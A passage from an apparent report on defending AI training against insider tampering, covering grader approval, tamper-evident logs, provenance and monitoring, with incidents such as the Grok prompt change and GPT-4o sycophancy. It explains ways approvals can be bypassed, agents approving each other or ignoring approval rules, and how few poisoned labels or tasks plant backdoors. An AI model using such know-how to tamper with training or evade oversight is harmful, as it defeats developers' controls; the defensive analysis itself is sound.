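| Writing graders and evaluating the trained model | Reward a trait and omit it from the tests |
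| Launching runs and editing the launch rules | Admit an unapproved grader for one run, then restore the rule |
| Launching runs and releasing the model | Release a checkpoint other than the one the evaluators tested |
| Evaluating the model and deciding on its release | Play down a bad result that would delay the launch |

A researcher can safely both write graders and launch runs, as long as the training system accepts only graders that other people have approved. Most researchers need to do both, so this software check is more practical than splitting the job. Writing graders will probably be harder to separate from evaluation, because the person who knows what a grader rewards also knows what to test for. That person could suggest tests while someone else decides which ones to run and keeps the results.

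Google grants programs permissions based on the job they do. Each program runs under a service identity, which is the service's own account, and only the few employees responsible for that service can start or modify programs under that identity. An AI developer could give separate identities to reward-model training, grading and release. A researcher who changed teams would then lose her old team's permissions.

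For data filters, Banerjee and Aarne would also restrict who understands the system. One team might detect spam and another hidden messages, so that no insider on either team could work out how to get past all the filters. They acknowledge that this slows work and concentrates power in the few people who know the complete pipeline. Another objection applies to graders, since a reviewer can't judge a new bonus without knowing what else the reward contains. So it seems better to restrict who can change graders and let a larger group read them.

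### One grader change, from proposal to run

Suppose a researcher proposes a change to the medical rubric described earlier, reducing the penalty for making up a dosage from −4 to −2 because the grader has been marking some correct dosages as invented. A tamperer who wanted a less careful model could propose the same edit and give the same reason.

She submits the complete grader: the rubric, the grading prompt, the exact version of the model that applies it, the code that extracts its verdicts, and all the settings. Software then computes one digest over the whole package. The settings must be included because, as with the mathematics checkers described earlier, they can determine which answers count as correct. At Google, too, nobody can change the command-line options of a protected program without review. If another company hosts the grading model, however, the digest can cover only the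 model's name, so it would still match if the host changed the weights behind that name.

Reviewers then examine the proposal. SLSA requires two trusted people, either the author and a reviewer or two reviewers, and the platform must show them clearly what will result if they accept. For ordinary code, showing the changed lines may be enough. The effect of changing a rubric score from −4 to −2 is harder to see. An answer that advises urgent care and makes up a dosage would now earn three of the eight available points, or about 0.38, up from 0.13. Reviewers would be more likely to notice that the score had tripled if the system also ran the old and new graders on a fixed sample of rollouts and showed them both sets of scores.

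Approval applies to the digest, so it lapses if the researcher edits anything afterwards. This stops someone from getting approval for a harmless change and then replacing it with a harmful one. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, an earlier version of the framework, warns that repeating the review after every edit adds substantial friction, and it lets organisations accept the risk instead. Accepting that risk is hard to defend for a grader, because deleting one minus sign after approval could reverse what the model learns.

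Under SLSA's rule, the approval is also valid in only one context, such as a particular branch of a repository. A reward bonus for short answers might be harmless in a small mathematics experiment but dangerous in the medical training of a flagship model. Anyone moving it from the experiment to the flagship model would need a new review.

Next, an isolated build system, which the researcher can't alter, packages the approved version and signs a record of what went into it. When she launches the run, the training system computes the grader's digest and compares it with the approved one. On Borg, the central controller makes an equivalent check before issuing the cryptographic credentials that a program needs to communicate with other services. If the check fails, the program doesn't start, even if the employee had permission to launch it. A training cluster could issue credentials to graders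 in the same way and ignore scores from any program without them.

An approval system has to check the actual file shortly before using it. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built an approval system for AI agents whose first version checked only the description of an action, so an agent could get a file approved, swap it for another and run the substitute. The later version rechecked the file's digest just before running it and made each approval valid for a single use. A grader has to work for weeks, so a developer would need to adapt the single-use rule, perhaps by having each approval name one training run and expire when that run ends.

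A check at launch is also not enough for a long run. Google re-checks running programs at least once a day and alerts the owners of any that no longer comply. Training needs closer attention. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) explains that restarting training is so expensive that many software libraries let engineers add data or code to a run in progress. *Interactive Training 2* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system that puts all requests to change a run, whether from people, scripts or AI agents, into one queue. The training program applies them at fixed points and records each result. The system has no approval step, which Zhang and colleagues say high-stakes use would need. The queue would be a natural place to add one, since the software could hold any request that affected the reward until reviewers approved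 it.

### Emergencies and administrators

Google lets engineers bypass its check in an emergency, because fixing an outage may require code that nobody has had time to review. The engineer must give a reason. The system then logs the job with a snapshot of the code and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service.

Training runs need such an override less than online services do. When a service fails, its users must wait for a fix, but an engineer can stop a faulty training run and resume it later from a checkpoint, though the hardware sits idle in the meantime. Developers could therefore let many people stop a run while requiring at least two people to change its grader. The reversed sign in OpenAI's 2019 experiment did its damage while the researchers slept, and anyone on duty with the power to stop the run could have limited that damage.

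A developer that allows an override must decide what to do with the weights trained under it. In SLSA, a lapse in a control ends its continuity, and the organisation can claim protection again only from a later version of the code. Weights are harder to repair than code, because a day of training under a bad grader affects every later checkpoint, whereas an engineer can review an emergency code fix the next day and remove it. The safest course is to return to the last checkpoint before the override, unless reviewers later approve the exact grader that ran.

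Administrators can defeat the procedure by switching it off. SLSA gives the example of an administrator who removes the protection from a branch, adds a change, and restores the protection to hide what she did. The earlier SLSA text recommends that administrators follow the same rules as everyone else and that changes to the rules go through their own review. It also suggests setting the rules at a higher level of the organisation, where a repository's administrators can't edit them. At Google, a change to a service's policy is a code change that needs review.

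In another SLSA example, an employee of the code-hosting platform sends altered code to one build system and the normal version to everyone else. In training, reviewers would see the unaltered grader while the cluster received a different one. The digest check would reveal the difference only if the training system computed the digest from the file it received and took the list of approved digests from a place where the platform's staff couldn't write. So the platform, the list and the cluster should have different administrators. At a small company, one person may well administer all three and could bypass the procedure.

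### Experiments too numerous to review

Google accepts that human review before deployment does not suit some work, such as the iterative development of machine-learning code. It uses alternative controls there but does not describe them. Chaudhuri and colleagues, also at Google, give several reasons for the difficulty. Datasets are too large for people to review after every transformation. Training often consists of improvised steps across several systems, with no central script for a reviewer to approve. The specialised hardware used for training is also hard to isolate.

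A team that tries hundreds of grader variants to find one worth keeping can't have two people read each one carefully, but it can control where the results go. Google already allows development jobs to run with fewer controls if they have no access to sensitive data. Similarly, a developer could let researchers use any grader on an experimental model, but require approval before anyone uses a grader, dataset or checkpoint from that work to train a model meant for release. Reviewers would then read one final version instead of hundreds of drafts.

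The rule would have to cover text that experimental models write, because a researcher could use that text to move a disposition from an experimental model into a released one without copying any weights or graders. Banerjee and Aarne cite research on subliminal learning, in which a model with a certain trait generates text that appears unrelated to the trait, and a second model acquires the trait by training on that text. This works only if both models come from the same base model, as they often would within one company.

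Reviewers can also save time by approving a range of values in advance. In a demonstration by Zhang and colleagues, the model GPT-5.5 adjusted the settings of a reinforcement-learning run on number puzzles, including the clip range and task difficulty. Accuracy on the hardest puzzles rose from 3.2% in the round without the agent to 23.2% in the best round with it, though this was not a controlled comparison. The agent could intervene every 10 iterations in seven rounds of 100 iterations, or about 70 times. Approving that many adjustments one by one would be tedious. The software already limits each numerical setting to a range that the developer can declare, so reviewers could approve that range once instead. They would have to assume that a tamperer would choose the most harmful value in the range every time.

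### Three incidents

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with model training. The company said, in a statement quoted by Futurism, that the intern "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project in the commercial technology team, and that this did not affect commercial projects or ByteDance's large models. Posts on Chinese social media described injected code and altered parameters and, according to Fortune (2024), alleged up to $10 million in damage. *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* (Chen) reports that the company called such accounts exaggerated and inaccurate.

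This looks like sabotage, and there is no public evidence that the intern tried to give a model a particular disposition. But it happened in a research project, where developers are most likely to relax their controls. Restrictions on what enters a released model would have protected ByteDance's products but not the project itself. If the posts describe the method correctly, the company would also have needed a launch check on research jobs.

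The May 2025 incident at xAI involved a prompt rather than a reward. Grok, the company's chatbot on the social network X, had started bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other things. xAI said in a statement on X that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt early on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The person had bypassed xAI's review process for prompts. The company promised further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and said it would publish Grok's prompts and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

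xAI had a review rule, but its systems let an unreviewed prompt go live. A check like Google's, at the point where the prompt takes effect, is meant to prevent this. xAI was also lucky that the change was to a prompt, because users noticed it within hours and the company could restore the old version. An altered reward might have shown its effects only after weeks of training, and xAI would have had to train the model again.

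OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o went through the company's normal process but still made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Offline tests and a small user trial had good results. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update on 25 April. It began to withdraw the update three days later.

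Nobody tampered here, and more approvers would probably not have helped, because everyone was looking at the same favourable results. OpenAI also thought the problem might have come from combining several changes that had each seemed beneficial. Reviewers who approve one change at a time can miss such interactions, so they should also examine the complete reward before a major run. A tamperer could have proposed the thumbs-up signal openly and collected the same approvals, so approval alone may not prevent tampering.

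### How much a second approver adds

Call a person compromised if she is dishonest or an intruder controls her account. Suppose that an author and a reviewer each have a 2% chance of being in that state, for unrelated reasons. The chance that both are is

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%.

On this calculation, the reviewer makes an unauthorised change 50 times less likely to have everyone's consent. But people in one company are rarely so independent. They may report to the same superior, use laptops with the same security flaw, or rely on the same AI model. Add a 1% chance of some shared cause that compromises both at once, and the total becomes

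0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0004 ≈ 0.0104, or about 1.04%.

This 1.04% risk is 26 times the earlier figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. The chance that the author is compromised is now 2.98%, so the reviewer reduces the risk by a factor of less than three. Adding a second reviewer exposed to the same shared cause would lower the risk only to just over 1.00%, while halving the chance of the shared cause would lower it to 0.54%. A developer with one more reviewer to assign should therefore choose someone with a different manager and different equipment.

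The percentages are invented, and the calculation optimistically assumes that an honest reviewer always recognises a bad change. If an honest reviewer misses half of the bad changes, the total rises to about 2.0%. SLSA does not address reviewers who collude, reviewers deceived by a well-disguised change, or reviewers who approve without reading, though it suggests using more reviewers or more senior ones against collusion, with diminishing returns.

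Who picks the reviewer also matters. An intruder who has stolen several accounts will send her change to one of them for review if she can. With 50 possible reviewers, each compromised independently with a probability of 2%, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Random assignment reduces the chance that any one change goes to a compromised reviewer to 2%, provided that the intruder can't keep resubmitting the change until she gets the reviewer she wants.

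### AI agents as authors and reviewers

SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so an AI agent can write a change but can't supply either of the two approvals. The number of other people who must approve the change depends on whose account the agent uses. If the agent has its own account, two human reviewers must approve. If it works under a researcher's account, the software records her as the author and requires approval from only one other person. If she hasn't read what the agent wrote, only one human has reviewed the change.

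Coding agents also make it easier for one person to both write and approve a change. SLSA describes a person who controls a robot account as well as her own, so that she can write a change with one and approve it with the other. Any researcher with a coding agent is potentially in that position. SLSA suggests barring robot accounts from writing or reviewing code, or requiring more human reviewers when a robot takes part. It permits exceptions for trusted robots such as Dependabot, which updates the software components that a program uses, but only if the robot has defined tasks and no single person can influence its identity or code. A general coding agent that follows one researcher's instructions would not qualify.

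As agents write more of the code, developers will want to use AI models to review it. If one copy of a model writes a change and another reviews it, a secret loyalty in that model would be a shared cause like the one in the calculation above. Jing quotes an industry analysis that similarly warns that agents can in effect approve their own requests "by routing through each other". Jing's system separates planning, approval, execution and auditing, but the experiments don't cover collusion between agents. A reviewing model from a different developer would be less likely to have the same loyalty, though it could miss the same mistakes if its training was similar. AI review is probably most useful in addition to human approval, to catch ordinary errors and direct people to the lines that need attention.

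Instructions alone will not ensure that an agent follows the approval procedure. When Jing told three commercial models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, they still allowed most of those in the test. So the approval rule has to run in software that the agent can't modify.

Banerjee and Aarne expect lost speed to be a major obstacle, because many integrity measures slow researchers down and companies avoid adopting them. If a team makes 30 grader changes a week and two reviewers spend 20 minutes each on every change, review takes 20 hours, or about half of one person's working week. Waiting for approval may be a bigger loss, since a researcher may have to leave expensive hardware idle in the meantime. Automated checks also block some legitimate work. Jing's system wrongly refused 11.1% of ordinary tasks, though this result comes from a single preprint about general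 computer work, and a system for training changes might do better or worse.

With AI agents, the number of changes could grow much faster than the number of reviewers. At 40 minutes each, reviewing 300 changes a week would take 200 hours, or five people working full time, and reviewers would be under pressure to approve changes without reading them. Google could introduce its rules more easily because most of its teams already shared one code repository and reviewed one another's work. It advises other organisations to introduce the rules in stages. An AI developer could begin with the graders and reward weights of models meant for release, which matter more than experimental code and change less often.

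### Controls that bind executives

A chief executive can get a grader changed without having an account on the training cluster. She can order one engineer to write the change and others to approve it, and replace anyone who refuses, so the approvals are not independent of one another.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends protections against insiders once AI systems can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams in fields such as AI. At that point, a developer should be able to argue strongly that even malicious insiders with the greatest possible access would gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require restrictions on employees and contractors "up to and including the company's CEO", as well as on the most privileged technical staff.

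The restrictions are meant to stop insiders from bypassing the company's internal usage policy. The policy lists unauthorised modification of models as one danger to account for, but it does not prescribe an approval procedure for rewards. Anthropic presents this as a recommendation for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to it unilaterally. Its own plans include keeping central logs of all critical development work and using AI systems to search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders.

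Software can remove some of an executive's power. The company can deny her account permission to approve graders or edit the launch rules, and it can assign reviewers at random so that she can't choose them. It could also require someone she can't dismiss, such as an independent board member, to sign any change to the approval rules. Employees might still obey an improper order, but more of them would have to know about it, and any one of them could refuse or report it.

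That protection is weaker when many people in a company go along with a scheme. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as examples of what concentrated power without accountability can lead to. At Volkswagen, several employees helped equip cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The software was much like a backdoor in a model. Controls on individual employees can't prevent this if the company itself wants the result. According to SLSA, its rules don't directly protect users from a producer that sets out to harm them, so users need some other basis for trust. For an AI developer, that could be an outside audit of who approved each change.

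## Logs and provenance for reward models, graders and labels

An auditor who wants to know who approved a change has to rely on the developer's own records, which the people under audit may be able to edit. Most training logs are ordinary files. Zhang and colleagues built one of the more careful logs into their system for changing live runs. This journal records the sequence number, type and time of each event, and the source of each request. In one run, an AI agent requested a checkpoint at 6:01:46, and an entry two seconds later recorded that the software had saved it at step 200. These entries are enough to reconstruct a run if nobody has tampered with them. But the journal is a text file, and the paper describes no signatures or other protection against editing. Someone with write access could replace the agent's name with a colleague's, or delete a request and renumber the rest, and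 the file would still look normal.

Banerjee and Aarne call for tamper-proof logging as part of a developer's basic security. Preventing every edit is difficult, so most designs are tamper-evident instead, which means that someone can detect an edit later.

### Making a record hard to falsify

A digest ties a log entry to a particular file. If the entry for a training step contains the grader's digest and stays intact, nobody can later pass off a different grader as the one that ran.

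A digital signature ties a log entry to its author. The signer uses a secret key to compute a number from the entry, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the number was made from that entry with that secret key. An intruder who steals the secret key can sign false entries, so developers should keep secret keys in hardware that employees can't copy them from.

To make earlier edits visible, the software can chain the entries by including the previous entry's digest in each new one:

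dᵢ = H( entryᵢ, dᵢ₋₁ )

H is the function that computes the digest. Suppose a log has one entry for each of 10,000 training steps and a tamperer changes entry 6,000. Its digest no longer matches the one stored in entry 6,001. She can hide the change by recomputing every digest from there to the end, which takes less than a second. The chain therefore gives little protection against an administrator unless somebody outside her control holds a copy of a later digest. A single 32-byte digest covers everything before it. If the developer sends the latest one to an auditor every hour, a tamperer has at most an hour to rewrite an entry unnoticed, and the auditor learns nothing about the training.

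The auditor's digest can reveal an edit but can't restore the original entry. To restore it, the developer needs a copy in write-once storage, which blocks changes and deletions until a set date. Some products let a senior administrator lift the block, and that option should be off.

Large logs often use a Merkle tree instead of a simple chain. The software computes a digest of each record, then a digest of each pair of digests, and repeats the pairing until one digest remains. For a training step with 4,096 rollouts, this takes 12 rounds of pairing. An auditor who holds the final digest can check any one rollout with 12 other digests, or 384 bytes, without seeing the other rollouts.

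These methods protect an entry only after the software has written it. A tamperer who controls the logging program can enter a false score, and the chain will preserve it. It helps to have separate programs record the two ends of a transfer, with the grader signing the score it sends and the training system logging the score it receives. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of the company's safety and security goals, reports that Anthropic now signs all the token traffic between its internal systems, and that by October 2026 the signatures had revealed one rare and harmless integrity fault. Developers could sign reward scores in the same way.

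### What the record should contain

Provenance is the record of where an artefact came from and which people or programs did what to it. For training data, the Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) recommends a manifest that lists each source with its version, origin, digests and content statistics, along with every processing step. It also recommends that developers protect the record of their data mix (for example, 80% from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums), because someone could bias a model by changing the proportions.

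That manifest describes datasets. A record of rewards also has to cover the graders and each score they assign.

| Record | Contents | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for a reward model | Both answers, the choice, the labeller's code number, the batch, the date, the instructions in force | Find batches or labellers with an unusual preference |
| Training of a reward model | Digests of the base weights, code and finished weights; settings; random seeds | Train the reward model again without a suspect batch |
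| A grader's criteria | Rubric, tests or reference answers; grading prompt; answer-extraction code; tolerances and time limits | Compare what two versions count as correct |
| A grader's surroundings | Exact version of any grading model; digest of the sandbox image, meaning the files the sandbox starts with | Rebuild the grader as it ran |
| A grader's inputs | The parts of a rollout that the grader may read | Find graders that received anything else |
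| A rollout | The task, the checkpoint that wrote it, the full output, the environment's responses, the exact text sent to the grader | Score the same attempt with another grader |
| A rollout's scores | Every component score and its weight, the grader version, the final reward, whether the update used it | Find the component that favoured a behaviour |

The component scores matter because a bonus can go unnoticed in a total. Suppose an answer earns 0.7 for correctness and 0.1 for style, and someone has added 0.05 for mentioning her company. A log of totals would show only 0.85, which a slightly better answer could earn without the bonus.

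Summary statistics can hide tampering too. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents put a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. So few documents would barely change the token counts in a manifest, so the developer needs records of individual examples as well.

### The error that exposed Claude's reasoning

Anthropic's own training errors are a good argument for recording what each grader may read. In December 2025, the company revised its *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) to clarify that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought. The technical error described earlier went against this practice by exposing Claude Mythos's chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of rollouts. In its 2026 risk report on Mythos, Anthropic traced the error to graphical computer use, office work, and a small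 set of science and engineering environments. The company doesn't know how much the error changed the model's reasoning, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. Someone who wanted a model to conceal a loyalty might deliberately expose its chain of thought to the reward function in the same way.

If the fault lay in the software that assembled the graders' inputs, every grader's digest would have matched the approved one throughout. The error would show only in a record of the text each grader received. A program could use that record and a list of permitted inputs to check every rollout.

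Redwood Research thinks a much smaller effort would probably have been enough: someone reading 100 random samples of the exact input to the reward function, and knowing what to look for. The arithmetic supports this. If 8% of rollouts are affected, the chance that 100 random samples include none of them is

0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0002, or 0.02%.

Sampling works less well for rare errors. Redwood also describes an earlier fault in the training of Opus 4.6 that exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of the run. At that rate, a check of 100 random samples would have had at most a 1% chance of including an affected one, and a 95% chance would have required checking about 30,000. An automatic comparison across the whole log would find even a single case.

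The log would also support another test Redwood proposes, which is to change only the reasoning in a stored rollout, score it again, and see whether the reward changes. This could reveal a leak even if the list of inputs was wrong. Redwood estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours of work, and that building a fairly reliable check would have taken one person a couple of weeks.

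A Redwood author speculates that many groups at Anthropic were building training environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. A required field listing each grader's permitted inputs would make each group decide what its graders should see. The field might also have helped with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic exposed that model's reasoning to oversight, apparently because its priorities on avoiding this were unclear.

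### Tracing a behaviour to a batch of labels

Suppose customers report that a new coding model keeps recommending one small cloud company. Investigators use the digests of the saved checkpoints to confirm that the files are the originals, then ask each checkpoint 500 test questions. The company appears in about 4% of answers from checkpoints up to step 6,000 and in 31% at step 7,000.

The rollout log for those 1,000 steps contains about 4.1 million attempts. The investigators compare the component scores on questions where some attempts named the company and others didn't. Correctness scores are the same on average, but the reward model's scores are 0.3 higher for answers that name the company. The log also shows that the training system switched from version 14 of the reward model to version 15 at step 6,000. When the investigators score the stored answers with both versions, only version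 15 gives higher scores to answers that name the company.

They then compare the provenance of the two versions. The base weights, code, settings and seeds match, but version 15 was also trained on three new batches of 20,000 comparisons. In comparisons where only one answer named the company, labellers chose that answer 52% of the time in the first batch, 49% in the second and 94% in the third. A reward model trained without the third batch does not score answers higher for naming the company.

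The batch's record gives the vendor, the dates and the code numbers of 41 labellers. If three labellers account for the pattern, the investigators would look at those three first. If all 41 show it, someone may have altered the labels after collection or secretly added a line to the instructions. The developer can't tell which from its own records, because the labels were made elsewhere.

Real investigations are slower and messier. The Deep Feed (2026) reports that mentions of goblins by OpenAI's models rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI didn't retire the "Nerdy" personality until March 2026, after it had connected the personality to the goblins. The shares given earlier imply that this personality mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of the others. Such a large difference is easy to find, but only if the log records which personality wrote each answer.

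The habit had also entered other training data through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Some of those examples presumably came from earlier models that already had the habit. A provenance record should therefore identify the checkpoint that generated each example. Otherwise, an investigator may find many references to goblins in a dataset but no reward that explains them.

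### What a developer can afford to keep

A rollout log takes far less storage than a complete history of the weights. The figures in the table are for a hypothetical run of 10,000 steps, with 4,096 rollouts per step and a model of one trillion parameters at two bytes each.

| What the developer keeps | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A checkpoint from every step | 10,000 × 2 TB | 20 PB |
| A checkpoint from every 100th step | 100 × 2 TB | 200 TB |
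| All rollouts, at 20 KB each | 10,000 × 82 MB | 0.8 TB |
| All rollouts, at 800 KB each | 10,000 × 3.3 GB | 33 TB |
| A digest of the weights at every step | 10,000 × 32 bytes | 320 KB |

If each rollout takes 20 KB, or roughly 5,000 tokens of English text, the log of the whole run is less than half the size of one checkpoint. A 200,000-token agent rollout would take about 800 KB, and screenshots would add more. A developer with the budget to train such a model could still afford to store the log.

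The rollout log can't show the model's state at a given step, or whether the weights changed only as the scores implied. Somebody could raise the learning rate for chosen batches, edit the update code or replace the weights without making any logged score incorrect. The investigators in the example also needed old checkpoints to find out when the behaviour began. Saving a checkpoint every 100 steps would let them narrow this down to 100 steps, using 1% of the storage needed to save every step. Saving a digest of the weights at each remaining step would take almost no extra space. Investigators can't run test questions on a digest as they can on a checkpoint. Its main use is to let someone who re-runs that stretch of training check the result against it.

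The stored rollouts are also worth stealing, because a competitor could train its own model on millions of scored attempts. At 0.8 TB, they are easier to smuggle out than 2 TB of weights. The log therefore needs strict limits on who can read it as well as protection against edits.

### Signing tools and whether they handle rewards

Existing tools could store much of this record, though most were designed for ordinary software or finished models. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) surveys several of these tools and then presents a new system from Intel Labs.

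The Open Source Security Foundation's Model Signing project lets a developer sign a model file so that others can confirm it is authentic. This should work for reward models too, but the signature doesn't record how the developer made the model. SLSA, whose source code rules the previous section described, also has a format for recording how software was built, and some developers have begun to use it for fine-tuning.

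Another tool, in-toto, collects attestations, which are signed statements that a person or program carried out a particular step. The project's owner writes a policy that lists the steps in order and who must perform each one, and in-toto checks the attestations against it. A developer could use it to require that someone other than the supplier check the labels' quality before reward-model training begins. The tool would confirm that the right person signed for the check, but not that they did it well.

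Many researchers already use experiment trackers such as Weights & Biases, which record settings and results in detail. Spoczynski and colleagues note that these trackers typically don't authenticate what they record, so they are convenient for research, but their records are weak evidence when an insider could have altered them.

In Atlas, a program attached to each stage of training computes digests of the stage's inputs and outputs. The stage runs in a trusted execution environment, a processor feature that isolates a program's memory from the rest of the machine and can produce signed evidence of what is running. When the stage ends, Atlas signs an attestation with a key generated in that environment. The attestation includes digests of the inputs' attestations, so a verifier can trace a finished model back to its data. Atlas stores the results in a Merkle tree to which the software can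 only add entries.

Before a stage begins, Atlas checks who signed its inputs, compares their digests with known good values, and checks how earlier stages ran. But someone has to decide which values are good, so if a biased reward model gets through review, Atlas will accept it every time.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning the small language model BERT and a program that ranks search results. Atlas added less than 8% to training time. It could in principle treat reward models and graders like any other inputs, but neither test involved reinforcement learning, so the results don't show how it would perform in a loop that produces thousands of new rollouts and scores at every step. Signing one Merkle digest per step would keep the work manageable, because the run above would need only 10,000 signatures for its 41 million rollouts.

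Using Atlas on a frontier model faces larger obstacles. The 2025 paper reports that hardware attestation for graphics processors, which do most of the work in training, was still hard to integrate, and it leaves support for training across many machines to future work. It also excludes physical attacks on the hardware, which matter if the tamperer works in the data centre. The 8% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much overhead the same protection would add for a trillion-parameter model.

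### Labels that come from a vendor

In *Building Trust in AI*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller describe every handover between the organisations that build a model as a possible point of compromise, and ask how a developer can know that outside contractors followed its procedures exactly. For preference labels, the developer's record usually starts at delivery, after a label has passed through a worker's account, the vendor's labelling website and quality checks, and perhaps a subcontractor. If an intruder changes labels in the vendor's database before delivery, the altered labels still reach the developer with a valid signature.

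The vendor's software could instead send the developer a digest of each label as soon as the worker submits it. A label changed after that would no longer match its digest. This would be especially useful if, for example, the vendor discovered that an intruder had access to its systems for three weeks. The developer would have to decide whether to trust the labels from that period, and could check each one against its digest for later changes. Without the digests, it may have to discard the labels, pay for new ones, and retrain any reward model that used them.

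Early digests don't help when a worker chooses the false label herself. The developer could send a random 5% of the comparisons, or 1,000 from a batch of 20,000, to a second vendor and measure how often its labels match the originals. If a dishonest worker falsified 400 labels on one subject, only about 20 would be in the sample, enough to change the agreement rate by at most two percentage points. Honest labellers disagree far more often than that, so the second vendor should see more of the comparisons on sensitive subjects.

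Outsiders can see very little of this chain. The LessWrong post *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* objects that an Anthropic system card lists contracted labelling as a category of training data but gives no provenance for individual datasets. Anthropic may keep that information privately, but if a vendor announced a breach, customers couldn't tell from the system card whether their model was trained on that vendor's labels.

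### Anthropic's "eyes on everything" goal

The central logs of critical development work described in the previous section are part of an "eyes on everything" state that Anthropic aims to reach by 1 January 2027. Anthropic would search those logs for concerning behaviour by AI systems as well as people. One stated purpose is to make sure that insiders, attackers or AI models haven't manipulated training.

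When Anthropic updated the roadmap on 19 October 2026, the goal was still listed with the same date, and the company had reported neither completion nor delay. Anthropic finished another goal, on automated security testing, ahead of schedule, but in May it moved the first phase of a project on extreme security from mid-May to the end of September. The public text, parts of which Anthropic has redacted, doesn't define "critical", so it is unclear whether the records will cover every grader change and component score. The schedule also leaves little room for delay, because Anthropic thinks AI systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027.

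Even with complete records, the developer would still have to judge whether the rewards were good. The thumbs-up signal that helped make GPT-4o sycophantic went through OpenAI's normal process, and a perfect log would have shown genuine ratings and an approved change. Anthropic tried checking a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards against the constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. It stopped doing this routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and a recent repeat on a sample of training data flagged nothing either. These results are mildly reassuring about ordinary mistakes but are weaker evidence about deliberate tampering, since a tamperer would try to choose rewards that each looked consistent with the constitution when viewed alone.

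## Monitoring training data and rewards for tampering

Secure records of training are useful only if someone searches them for tampering, and tampering may leave very little to find. In several recent experiments, between 32 and 250 poisoned items were enough to give a model a backdoor, and ordinary performance often changed little in the experiments that also tested it.

### How little poison is enough

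Early experiments on preference labels measured poisoned data as a share of the dataset. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) summarises work in which poisoning 1% to 5% of the data was enough to steer a model. In a set of 100,000 comparisons, that would be 1,000 to 5,000 false labels.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out a theoretical minimum. Their attacker can reverse labels in a finished dataset but can't add comparisons, and the developer trains on the result with direct preference optimization, which needs no reward model. For a simplified class of models, they proved that each reversed label changes the gradient (the push that training gives the weights) by a fixed amount. The size of that change is at most 2β, where β is a setting of the training method. To make training settle on a model of her choice, the attacker has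 to cancel the push that the original labels exert away from it. If that push has size G and she can tolerate a remaining push of ε, then

number of reversed labels ≥ (G − ε) / 2β.

With G = 50, β = 0.1 and ε = 0, she must reverse at least 250 labels. She may need many more, and for some targets no set of reversals works.

G is larger when more of the honest data contradicts what the attacker wants. Yang and colleagues also cite a proof that the number of false comparisons an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. In several experiments with backdoors, however, a roughly constant number was enough. This is probably because a general bias has to outweigh honest labels on the same subject, whereas a backdoor affects inputs that honest data hardly ever contains, so few honest labels oppose it. The proofs also cover models far simpler than a large language model.

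Poisoned preferences don't always have much effect on what a model writes. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, poisoned 10% of the pairs in a preference dataset and trained two models on it. On new prompts meant to trigger the backdoor, the unwanted behaviour rose from 1% to 30% of answers in Pythia-2.8B and from 1% to 7% in Qwen2.5-7B. When they instead used supervised fine-tuning with 2% to 10% of the examples poisoned, the attack succeeded on 82% to 100% of such prompts in all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario.

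This is only weak evidence that preference training is safer. Wu and colleagues ran each configuration once, and the two sets of experiments used mostly different models and data. Qwen had also learned the false preferences more thoroughly than its answers suggested. After training, it gave the poisoned choice a higher probability than the alternative in 99.6% of the poisoned pairs, up from 1.3%. A reward model that had learned those preferences could reinforce the behaviour over thousands of training steps, but this test didn't examine that.

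An attacker can also poison training that uses an ordinary program as the grader, without changing the program. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, added 200 poisoned items to sets of 8,000 to 13,000 mathematics, science and programming tasks, or about 2% of each set. They trained five models on each subject. When the trigger was present, the models trained on poisoned data gave harmful answers 61% to 76% of the time, compared with 11% to 26% for models trained on clean data. Accuracy on ordinary tasks differed by at most 1.4 percentage points. The grader's digest still matches the approved one and each score follows from the approved rule, so a monitor that checked only graders and scores would probably miss the attack, because the evidence is in the tasks.

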